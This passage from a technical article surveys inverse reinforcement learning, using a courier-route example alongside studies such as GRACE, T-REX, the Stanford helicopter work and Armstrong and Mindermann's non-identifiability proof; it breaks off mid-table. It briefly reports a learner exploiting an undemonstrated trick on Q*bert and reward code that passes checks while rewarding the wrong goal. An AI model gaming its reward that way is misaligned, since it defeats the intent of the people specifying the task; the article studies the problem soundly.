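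The rule had predictable faults. It treated slopes as obstacles because they span a range of heights, and underpasses as obstacles because the laser hits both floor and ceiling. It also marked stairs as passable. After refinement, the network marked slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles, so the drivers' demonstrations had corrected those errors. The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often the network was right. All the learned maps also showed extra obstacles beyond about 13 metres from the vehicle, the length of the demonstrations.

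### Advice about states and actions

A specialist who cannot write a rule for every state may still know that some states are worse than others. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, built a method that accepts such statements directly. It uses a tabular reward, and each piece of advice becomes a constraint:

value of a preferred option − value of an avoidable option ≥ ζ + δ

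A dispatcher might advise that an hour's wait at the depot is better than a crossing outside a school at closing time, without putting a number on either. The value being compared can be the Q-value of an action, or the long-run value or immediate reward of a state. The method makes the gap ζ as large as it can while fitting the demonstrations. The analyst can raise δ to make a piece of advice harder to override.

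Kunapuli and colleagues tested the method in four simulations. The table's last three columns give the number of pieces of each kind of advice.

| Task | States | About actions | About state values | About rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with pits | 25 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Sailing | 51 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Traffic signals | 256 | 45 | 2 | none |
| Motorway driving | 400 | 37 | 2 | 2 |

In the grid with pits, the learner without advice never reached the goal more than half the time. Advice brought it close to the best possible behaviour, and advice about states did so with few demonstrations. The advice about states was only that the goal should have the highest value and that pits should be worth less than other squares. Advice about states worked better than advice about actions in all four tasks except driving. Counting the pieces of advice understates how much information they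 contained, since one statement about states can cover a large part of the map.

The researchers also removed or altered a tenth of the states named in the advice. Missing advice did little damage, because the demonstrations made up for some of it, but wrong advice did more. Advice was especially valuable for states that the demonstrator never visited. An expert who always avoids a pit never shows how bad falling in would be, so a specialist has to supply that information. All of these tests were simulations with known right answers, and they do not show how accurate a working specialist's advice would be.

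### Noticing a missing feature and teaching it

Both the handwritten rule and the advice require someone to think of the relevant factor beforehand. Bobu and colleagues use the rationality coefficient β to look for signs that nobody did. If a person's behaviour looks close to random under every reward the features allow, the features may leave out a relevant factor.

In the courier's case, the log determines only the product of β and the penalty per minute. Leaving school streets out of the reward cut the estimate of that product from 0.448 to 0.076, so an analyst who held the penalty at its full value would estimate β at 0.17 instead of 1. A careless courier would also produce a low estimate, so the analyst couldn't tell from β alone whether the courier was careless or the reward left something out.

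In Bobu and colleagues' version, a person pushes a robot arm to correct it during a task. The program works out the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much larger, the person was probably trying to change something the robot has no feature for, and the robot prompts the person to teach it that feature.

The person then teaches the feature with "traces". To teach nearness to a laptop, they start with the arm directly above the laptop and move it steadily away. Every earlier point on the trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 31 points, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A small network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses the person's corrections or demonstrations to set the feature's weight.

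When the researchers gave the traces themselves, four were enough for simple features such as distance from a laptop. More complicated features, such as one that penalises passing between two objects, needed more. In tests with two features known and one missing, ten traces produced a reward closer to the true one than a network trained on ten full demonstrations did. The researchers then asked 12 volunteers with technical backgrounds to teach features in a simulator. When only one feature was missing, the volunteers' features also produced a more accurate reward than the network did. When the robot had to build its whole reward from features the volunteers had taught, there was no reliable advantage, although the comparison favoured the network, which had expert demonstrations from a real arm.

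The researchers told the volunteers which features to teach, so the study supports the claim that people can convey a feature they already have in mind. It did not test whether they would have thought of the laptop on their own, which is the harder part of choosing features.

Demonstrations can also neglect a feature that is on the list. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at widely varying distances, and the robot will conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) treat high variation between demonstrations as a sign of neglect and have the robot ask about the feature by name. They tested the question with 12 people and a real robot arm. On a score where the gap between the worst and best available trajectories equals 1, new demonstrations after a question raised the score by 0.021 on average. Demonstrations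 without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's own attempt lowered it by 0.016. These changes are small, and by design the robot always asked about the right feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons between trajectories to fill the same kind of gap. Both methods assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features.

### Can a computer find the features itself?

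Researchers have often presented neural networks as a way to avoid designing features by hand. In the 2015 study, Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this by withholding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour. The network received only the contents of each cell and had to learn the spatial relationships. It needed more demonstrations, but with enough of them it approached the performance of the network with hand-designed features. It could not have done better, because the researchers had calculated the true reward from those features. They argue that handmade features lose information when the input is real images, and that learned features could do better there.

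More demonstrations can therefore replace some of the work of designing features, but not a measurement that is missing from the input. Bobu and colleagues had the positions of the robot's joints and of every object in the scene, plus the orientation of the robot's hand, but they found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together because the network picked up accidental correlations. They chose one or the other by hand for each feature.

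Language models can also help choose what the reward depends on, since they already contain much general knowledge about what people care about. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write the reward function as a Python program. The system gives the language model some states that experts reached and some from random behaviour, and prompts it for code that scores the expert states higher. It then runs the code, finds states with the wrong scores and prompts the model for a revision. The system revises programs and keeps the best ones for up to 100 rounds, then trains an agent by reinforcement learning with the best program as its reward function.

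The main test used 20 tasks in BabyAI, a collection of small grid mazes with written instructions. GRACE had eight expert demonstrations per task, while the comparison method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), had 2,000. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The table gives success rates on some of the tasks, with an agent trained on the true reward as a benchmark.

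| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task version | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

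GRACE sometimes beat the true reward because its programs also paid for partial progress, which makes learning easier.

Part of GRACE's advantage over GAIL, 8 demonstrations against 2,000, probably comes from its input. GAIL's network worked from images of the maze, while GRACE's programs read a grid of numbers that gave each object's type and colour, and details such as whether a door was locked. Somebody had already turned the picture into these features. The researchers also decided, for both methods, that only the last state of an expert's run counted as a success.

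The three tasks marked "new" were invented in case the language model had seen the public ones during its training. Two of them are uninformative because even the true reward produced almost no successes. On the third, GRACE's success rate was less than half that of the true reward. One task is weak evidence, but the result leaves open how much GRACE's results on the public tasks depend on the language model having seen those tasks before.

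GRACE's programs perfectly separated expert states from other states on held-out data in every BabyAI task, even where the agent then failed. A program can therefore pass this test and still reward the wrong goal. In the two-door task, the code often ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues note that a relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors, but a person may have to notice that one is needed.

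Results on simulated robots were more mixed. With 200 demonstrations, GAIL scored 5,521 on a four-legged robot, and GRACE scored 5,707 or 6,085 depending on the language model. On a humanoid, GAIL scored 6,521, while GRACE scored 5,809 and 5,921. The researchers suspect that language models reason poorly over the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's body. The reward for a one-legged hopping robot has a similar weakness. It is higher when the first two numbers in the state are negative, and a comment in the code notes that the expert's values were typically negative. The code is easy to read, but it only summarizes the data and doesn't capture the purpose of hopping.

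The reward code for setting a timer on an Android phone makes more sense, perhaps because the screen has words on it. It gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits, and 100 when all the digits match, whether or not the timer is running. Anyone who can read Python can check whether this reward matches the intended goal, which is much harder with a neural network.

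Other recent methods use the language model for a smaller task. Hwang and colleagues have it read a user's instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop, and mark which of the 19 numbers in the state matter. During training, their program adds noise to the other numbers and penalises the network if the reward changes. This beat earlier methods that learn from instructions by up to 15 per cent, with up to 4.7 times less data. The penalty discourages the network from using the unmarked numbers but does not delete them, so a mistake by the language model does not permanently remove useful information.

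*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) addresses an earlier step, choosing the candidate features. One language model plays a stakeholder, and another interviews it about what people might want from the task. They discuss which objectives the available observations can measure and code those as a small set of features.

| Method | The language model's part | What people supplied |
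| --- | --- | --- |
| Sapora and colleagues | Writes the reward as code | Demonstrations, examples of failure, a readable description of the state |
| Hwang and colleagues | Marks the relevant parts of the state | Demonstrations, instructions, a description of the scene |
| Merker and colleagues | Removes irrelevant items from a list of eight features | The list, the demonstrations and further demonstrations on request |
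| *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* | Proposes features and writes code for them | A task description and the list of available observations |

In each case the language model worked with measurements that people had already decided to collect. If asked why a courier might avoid the fastest route, a current model would probably suggest schools, tolls and roadworks, among other reasons. But it can't turn schools into a feature if the log contains only routes and times. Someone has to find out which streets have schools, and a dispatcher may be the only person who knows that the school on route A closed last year.

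## Collecting and screening demonstrations

Once the features are settled, the analyst must decide whose behaviour to record, how much of it and in which situations, and which records to throw out.

### Whose records, and how many

Who counts as an expert depends on the purpose. Forecasting how a town's couriers will respond to a new road requires demonstrations from typical couriers, including mediocre ones. Training a program to drive the van requires demonstrations from couriers worth learning from, and whoever picks them builds their own standard into the reward. A dispatcher and a head teacher would probably pick different couriers. If the dispatcher picks those with the shortest average trips, most of the records will show route A, and the inferred penalty for school streets will be low.

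More records reduce the effect of chance. In a log of 200 trips with the same proportions as the courier's 20, moving one trip from B to C would cut the penalty per minute to 0.434, compared with 0.325 in the log of 20. The number of records needed also depends on the method. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) compared seven methods on a simulated grid of 256 squares, where the reward depended on which of 16 regions the agent was in. The paper's own method did best with about 30 or more trajectories.

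More trips on the same three routes would never show how the courier feels about tolls, because none of the routes has a toll. The analyst needs records from other places, or can choose new situations in which to observe the courier, as a later section describes.

Discarding records is safest when the reason is unrelated to the choice itself, such as a broken tracker. Deleting the courier's two trips on route C just because they look like mistakes would leave the penalty per minute without an upper limit. Keeping only the best attempts also makes the demonstrator look more reliable than they are. That may not matter if the aim is to perform a task well, but it would make a forecast of their behavior inaccurate. The section on Google Maps discusses filtering trips further.

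### Two couriers in one log

Suppose one courier always takes route A, another always takes B, and each makes ten trips. The log doesn't show who drove. Under the softmax rule:

ln(10/10) = 0 = 2w₂ − 4w₁, which gives w₂ = 2w₁

Avoiding a school street seems to be worth exactly 2 minutes, but this isn't true for either courier. The courier who takes A won't spend four extra minutes to avoid two school streets, so avoiding each one is worth less than 2 minutes to that courier, while it is worth more than 2 minutes to the other.

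Suppose the town opens a road that takes 12 minutes and passes one school street. At 2 minutes per school street, it is as good as A and B, so the pooled model predicts that it will get a third of the trips. (Nobody took C, so its predicted share is close to zero.) But neither courier would use the new road. The first would stay on A rather than travel two more minutes to avoid one school street, and the second would stay on B rather than pass a school street to save two minutes.

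Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed inferring several rewards at once. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program gives each group a random reward to start with. It then estimates the probability that each trajectory i belongs to each group j:

zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ × Π πⱼ(a | s), multiplied over all the steps in trajectory i

Here ρⱼ is the group's share of all trajectories and πⱼ is the policy that the group's reward implies. The program then refits each group's reward, weighting each trajectory by z, and repeats both steps. One person's trajectories can belong to different groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants a safe trip to the shops one day and is rushing to a meeting the next.

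This would not work on the couriers' log, where each record contains a single choice. Ten trips by A and ten by B could equally well come from two consistent couriers or one indecisive courier. Longer records help because a driver in a hurry makes many hurried choices on one journey. A column with the drivers' names would show which explanation is right.

Each reward is also inferred from only part of the data. Separating the two couriers leaves ten trips each, from which the analyst can conclude only that a school street is worth less than 2 minutes to one courier and more than 2 to the other. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) used 100 demonstrations of each behaviour in simulated robot tasks, or 600 for a task with six behaviours.

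Choosing the wrong number of groups can make the grouping much less accurate. Mone and colleagues tested an earlier method, Ess-InfoGAIL, on a hopping robot with three behaviours. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, it scored 1.00 when set to find three groups, 0.58 for six and 0.42 for twelve. Their method first groups trajectories by similarity of movement, without a preset number of groups, and then fits one reward to each group. It grouped the demonstrations perfectly in three of five tasks. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) had already shown in *LiMIIRL* that grouping first gives a nearly optimal set of rewards if the behaviours are distinct enough.

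Mone and colleagues expected their method to find six groups of demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for a target, but it found twelve, because the arm could do each task with its elbow bent either way. The two elbow positions were a real difference in behaviour, but the true reward depended only on the position of the fingertip. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether two groups reflect different goals or different ways of reaching the same goal.

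### The Stanford helicopter

Even one expert with a single aim will miss it in a slightly different way each time. Researchers at Stanford had this problem when they taught model helicopters to perform aerobatics. Arora and Doshi's survey describes the helicopter's 24 reward weights as learned from a pilot's recorded flights, but the original paper gives a more complicated account.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, ran an IRL algorithm on a pilot's flight, but the weights it produced were often unsafe to fly, so they chose the weights by hand. They adjusted those for the features where the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's. For a forward flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in a simulator. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips,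 so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls.

The later work inferred the path the pilot meant to fly. For *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and typically kept the best five. Their pilot, Garett Oku, could fly aerobatics even with helicopters he had never seen before, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*.

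The researchers' program treats each of Oku's flights as an inaccurate copy of one intended path, and each copy has its own timing and a slow drift in position. The program alternates between lining up the flights in time and estimating the path, which must also roughly obey a model of the helicopter's dynamics. The researchers could not just average the flights, because Oku flew them at different speeds and the average might be physically impossible.

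Oku also knew things about the manoeuvres that his flights did not show. For example, he knew that a flip should stay in one place, although his own flips drifted. The researchers treated this as an extra measurement of the intended path and allowed some error, because nobody can flip a helicopter exactly in place. They also added his advice that loops should lie in a vertical plane.

The reward penalised any departure from the inferred path. The researchers chose the penalties by hand and found that a fairly wide range worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the path almost exactly.

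| Manoeuvres | Taken from the pilot's flights | Set by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips, rolls and funnels (2006) | Which weights to raise or lower | The weights and the target path |
| Flips, loops and whole airshows (2010) | The target path, improved by advice | The penalties for leaving it |
| Landings with the engine off (2010) | Typical gliding speeds and the best final approach | A slower end to the approach, the landing target and the penalties |
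| "Chaos", a flip combined with a fast spin (2010) | The path of an ordinary flip | The speed of the spin and the penalties |

The researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to write a path for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, but the path inferred from demonstrations worked on its first flight. The helicopter also made 25 landings with the engine off, all without damage, and Oku agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. This approach depends on errors that vary from flight to flight, so it cannot remove a mistake the pilot makes every time, a problem discussed in the next section.

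### Learning from failures

The helicopter program used only good flights, and other early methods filtered out failures as noise. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, found a way to use them. Their method gives each feature two weights and adds them together. It adjusts one until the learner accumulates as much of the feature, on average, as the successful demonstrators did. The other comes from the failures:

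w = (learner's average − average in the failures) / λ

If the failures contain many collisions and the learner has few, the weight on collisions is negative, and the learner avoids them more strongly. If the learner and the failures are alike in some respect, such as progress towards the target, the weight is close to zero, so a failure that was partly right does little harm. The number λ starts large and then shrinks, so failures count for little at first and for more later.

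The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Adding failed demonstrations improved the learner's performance, even when the failed attempts also reached the target. They still helped when they came from only five starting positions and the successful demonstrations came from 2,000. The inferred reward was flat around the obstacle when the learner used successes alone, and adding failures correctly made it low there.

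They also had 47 recordings of an expert steering a real robot politely around people. They staged 59 failures in a simulator for safety, running into people, following them or standing too close. Nobody knew the true reward for politeness, so they fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, and treated these as the true rewards in the test. The method again did better than ordinary IRL, but this doesn't show that people would find the robot more polite.

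The method of Shiarlis and colleagues requires someone to label each attempt as a success or a failure. Labeling is usually much easier than writing a reward function, though the analyst must still supply the features. Staged failures are also limited to the mistakes that somebody thought of.

### Learning from rankings

Most attempts fall somewhere between success and failure, and a person may be able to put them in order. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such rankings in a method called T-REX. A neural network gives each state a reward, and Rᵢ is the total for trajectory i. The method applies the softmax rule to pairs of trajectories:

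P(j ranks above i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the rankings. Ordinary IRL infers a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, which ties the learner to the demonstrator's level. Because T-REX instead learns a reward that rises from the worst attempt to the best, a learner can try to score higher than the best attempt.

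The main test used eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations of each from partly trained programs. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs, from which the researchers cut thousands of shorter clips. They hid the on-screen score from the network. The table compares results from ranking the demonstrations by true score with results from rankings by paid online workers, who watched pairs of videos.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the workers ranked correctly | T-REX, workers' ranking |
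| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with true rankings and in five with the workers' rankings. Its very high scores on Q\*bert are weaker evidence than they seem, because the inferred reward predicted the true score poorly there and the learner had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

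Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human attempt in three games out of five. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had scored 2,600. Montezuma's Revenge and Hero both involve navigating a maze while pursuing several objectives, and 12 ranked attempts were apparently not enough for T-REX to learn them.

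Demonstrations may sometimes be ranked by date, without anyone judging them. On a simulated hopping robot, the best demonstration in the weakest set travelled 3.7 units. T-REX reached 15.1 with the true ranking, and 10.7 when the researchers assumed that later attempts in the demonstrator's training were better. A company with dated records of its trainees could try the same thing, if the trainees improved over time.

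### When no demonstrator is close to optimal

Rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead ask for an upper limit, εₖ, on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible result. They keep every reward that satisfies this condition for all the demonstrators:

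best possible value − value achieved by demonstrator k ≤ εₖ

For the two couriers, let c be the number of minutes a school street is worth. Always taking A wastes 2c − 4 minutes per trip if c is above 2, and always taking B wastes 4 − 2c if c is below 2. If the dispatcher is sure neither courier wastes more than one minute per trip, c must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. But the method assumes both couriers want the same thing. If they don't, this range is as misleading as the earlier figure of exactly 2.

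Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can be enough to infer a reward if together they cover the right situations. They illustrate this with a grid of 400 squares and 20 portals that move a traveller elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The error, measured as how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum entropy method, which a later section explains, the error barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to favour whatever is common in the pooled data, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

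The researchers also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model scored a perfect answer higher than a nearly perfect one 70 per cent of the time on average, against 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method. A reward that gave every answer the same score would have got 50 per cent.

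In both experiments, the researchers built the demonstrators, so they knew exactly what each one got wrong. A limit that is too low can rule out the true reward, and one that is too high leaves too many candidates. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance, but that check requires another way to recognise good behaviour. A dispatcher could probably rank the couriers, but might struggle to say how many minutes each one wastes.

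## Modelling how the demonstrator chooses

Once the records are ready, the analyst needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. The courier example has used the softmax rule so far, but real couriers also misjudge distances, follow habits and miss turnings. An analyst who ignores this will mistake some errors for preferences.

### Three standard models

Skalse and Abate list the three behavioural models that are most common in IRL. Two of them rely on the optimal Q-function, Q*, which gives the value of an action for someone who will choose perfectly from then on:

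Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, b), summed over the possible next states s′, where b is the best next action

Under exact optimality, the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q*. Boltzmann rationality applies the softmax rule to Q* instead, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)), summed over all actions b

Under the third model, causal entropy maximisation, the demonstrator wants reward but also varies their choices. They follow the policy that maximises:

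E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ], summed over the time steps t

H is entropy, which is zero when the demonstrator is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number α sets how much variety counts. The solution, which a later section derives, is also a softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(Q′(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q′(s, b)/α)

Here 1/α takes the place of β. Q′ is defined like Q*, but with α ln Σ exp(Q′(s′, b)/α) instead of the maximum. This term accounts for randomness in the demonstrator's later choices, and it grows with the number of good options.

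The two softmax models agree about a single choice, such as the courier's route, but they can differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose a left turn leads to one road, a right turn leads to a fork with two roads, and all three roads are equally good. Under Boltzmann rationality, the courier turns left half the time. Under causal entropy maximisation, with α = 1 and no discounting, the fork adds ln 2 to the value of turning right, so the courier turns right two-thirds of the time and uses each road equally often. An analyst who applied the Boltzmann model to this second courier would wrongly conclude that the courier preferred the roads on the right.

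Rust's explanation of the softmax rule gives a reason why extra options have value in themselves. If the courier knows things the log omits, such as which roads are clear today, two roads offer a better chance of a clear run than one.

### β and the size of the reward

The courier's trips determined only the product of β and the penalties. Sequences of decisions have the same limit, because doubling every reward doubles every Q*, and halving β then leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the third model, the probabilities stay the same if α doubles along with the rewards. If a second courier's estimated penalties were both twice as large as the first's, the second might mind minutes and schools twice as much, or might just be twice as consistent. Someone who has ridden with both couriers might know which.

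An error in the scale of the inferred reward often doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate point out that if only β or α is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks every policy in the right order, which is enough for a program that has to choose the best one. The scale does matter to an analyst who wants to compare two people's preferences or add them together.

### A navigator with the wrong time

Suppose the courier's navigator wrongly shows route A as taking 14 minutes instead of 10, and the courier believes it. The trips are still 6 by A, 12 by B and 2 by C. Comparing B with C gives the same penalty per minute as before, 0.448. But to the courier, A and B now differ only in their two school streets:

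ln(12/6) = 0.693 = 2w₂, which gives w₂ = 0.347 per school street

Dividing 0.347 by 0.448 gives 0.8, so avoiding a school street is worth 0.8 minutes to this courier. An analyst who assumes the courier knows the true times still gets 2.8 minutes.

The difference shows up when someone fixes the navigator. With the courier's real penalties and the correct time for A, 72 per cent of trips go by A, 24 per cent by B and 4 per cent by C. The analyst, who assumed the courier already knew the true time, expects A to stay at 30 per cent.

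Each extra minute the navigator displays for A lowers the implied value of avoiding a school street by half a minute. If it displayed more than about 15.5 minutes, the same 20 trips would imply that the courier likes driving past schools. The log records only the actual length of each trip, so the analyst would have to check the navigator or ask the courier to find out what time was displayed. The courier might also notice the error after a few trips by A, and the right model would then change partway through the log.

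### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In the navigator example, the analyst could explain the same trips with many combinations of belief and preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is much more general. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the observed behaviour.

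The table gives four planner–reward pairs that fit the courier's behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does what the courier does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The courier wants nothing and drives by habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else | The courier wants to do exactly what they do |
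| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else | The courier hates every choice they make |
| The reverse of the real planner | The real reward with its sign changed | The courier wants slow trips past schools and is systematically bad at getting them |

In the softmax rule, the last pair corresponds to changing the sign of both β and the reward, which leaves their product, and therefore every probability, the same.

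More data would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares preferences with scientific theories. It makes no practical difference which of two theories a scientist uses if both make identical predictions, but the choice between two accounts of a person's preferences can matter a great deal even if both fit the same behaviour. A program that acted on the reversed reward would send the courier on slow trips past schools.

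A preference for simplicity cannot select the true pair of planner and reward over its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. The first three pairs in the table need only that description and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The fourth pair is the reverse of the true one and needs only two more minus signs.

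They also conjecture that the true pair is more complicated than the first three, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. A realistic planner has to include the strength of each bias, for example how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and how much for wine. The rest of their argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

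### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. They answer this objection by arguing that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are exact opposites. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards could show which goal she has, but that test assumes she wants the same thing in both games and understands the rules.

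I take the objection to be right about practice and the theorem to be right about where the assumptions come from.

A dispatcher would immediately reject all four pairs in the table, but could not use the same common sense to decide whether a school street is worth 0.8 minutes or 2.8. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions.

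In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to build some of these shared assumptions into a program. Their simulated agents may have false beliefs, and may discount a reward that is d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, such an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches to the $100 on day 30. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee these switches, while a "sophisticated" one plans around them.

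In one example, an agent sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there. Another agent goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. Given an agent's path, the program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise.

In the main test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the long route on the café trip. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought so too, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would choose the café, but it suggests that they were not simply counting meals. When other people wrote their own explanations of single trips, the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the program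 and the people.

This approach requires someone who knows psychology to list the possible biases and write a formula for each. Someone must also know which facts the demonstrator might have been wrong about, such as whether a restaurant was closed.

### Learning the bias from data

An analyst who doesn't know which biases to list could try to learn the planner itself. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. They first trained the network to plan like the demonstrator, then adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

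Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the method needed two added assumptions. The first was that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. The second was either that the analyst knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. When the demonstrator was assumed to be close to optimal, the network first learned to plan optimally, then adapted to the demonstrator while the program inferred the rewards.

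The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grids. One was optimal and five had biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each also had a noisy version that followed the softmax rule. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner obtained by acting on the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

| Planner used for the inference | Without noise | With noise |
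| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes softmax choices | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts as optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned with no starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

The network with no starting point inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour best. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the two learned planners that worked. This is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct.

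Shah and colleagues concluded that the errors of an approximate planner outweigh the benefit of learning biases. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation had the right model and obtained 98 per cent of the maximum reward, against about 87 per cent with the learned planners. But with the noisy version of the same demonstrator, the exact calculation obtained only 9 per cent. The exact method is better when the analyst knows roughly how the demonstrator chooses, and learning is safer otherwise.

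Someone who knows the work can often supply tasks with known rewards. A dispatcher could tell the courier that a delivery is urgent and only time matters. A courier who knew the true times would then choose A over B by about six to one, while one who trusted the faulty navigator would choose them equally often. If the courier followed the instruction, a few such trips would help distinguish a false belief about travel times from a dislike of school streets.

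### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

Every model of a person is wrong to some extent, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic about this than Skalse and Abate.

| Work | What the analyst gets wrong | Measure of error in the reward | Result |
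| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Dynamics or discount factor | Whether the rewards are equivalent | No general guarantee |
| Skalse and Abate | Dynamics, discount factor or policy | Difference in how the rewards rank policies | Tiny mistakes can cause large errors |
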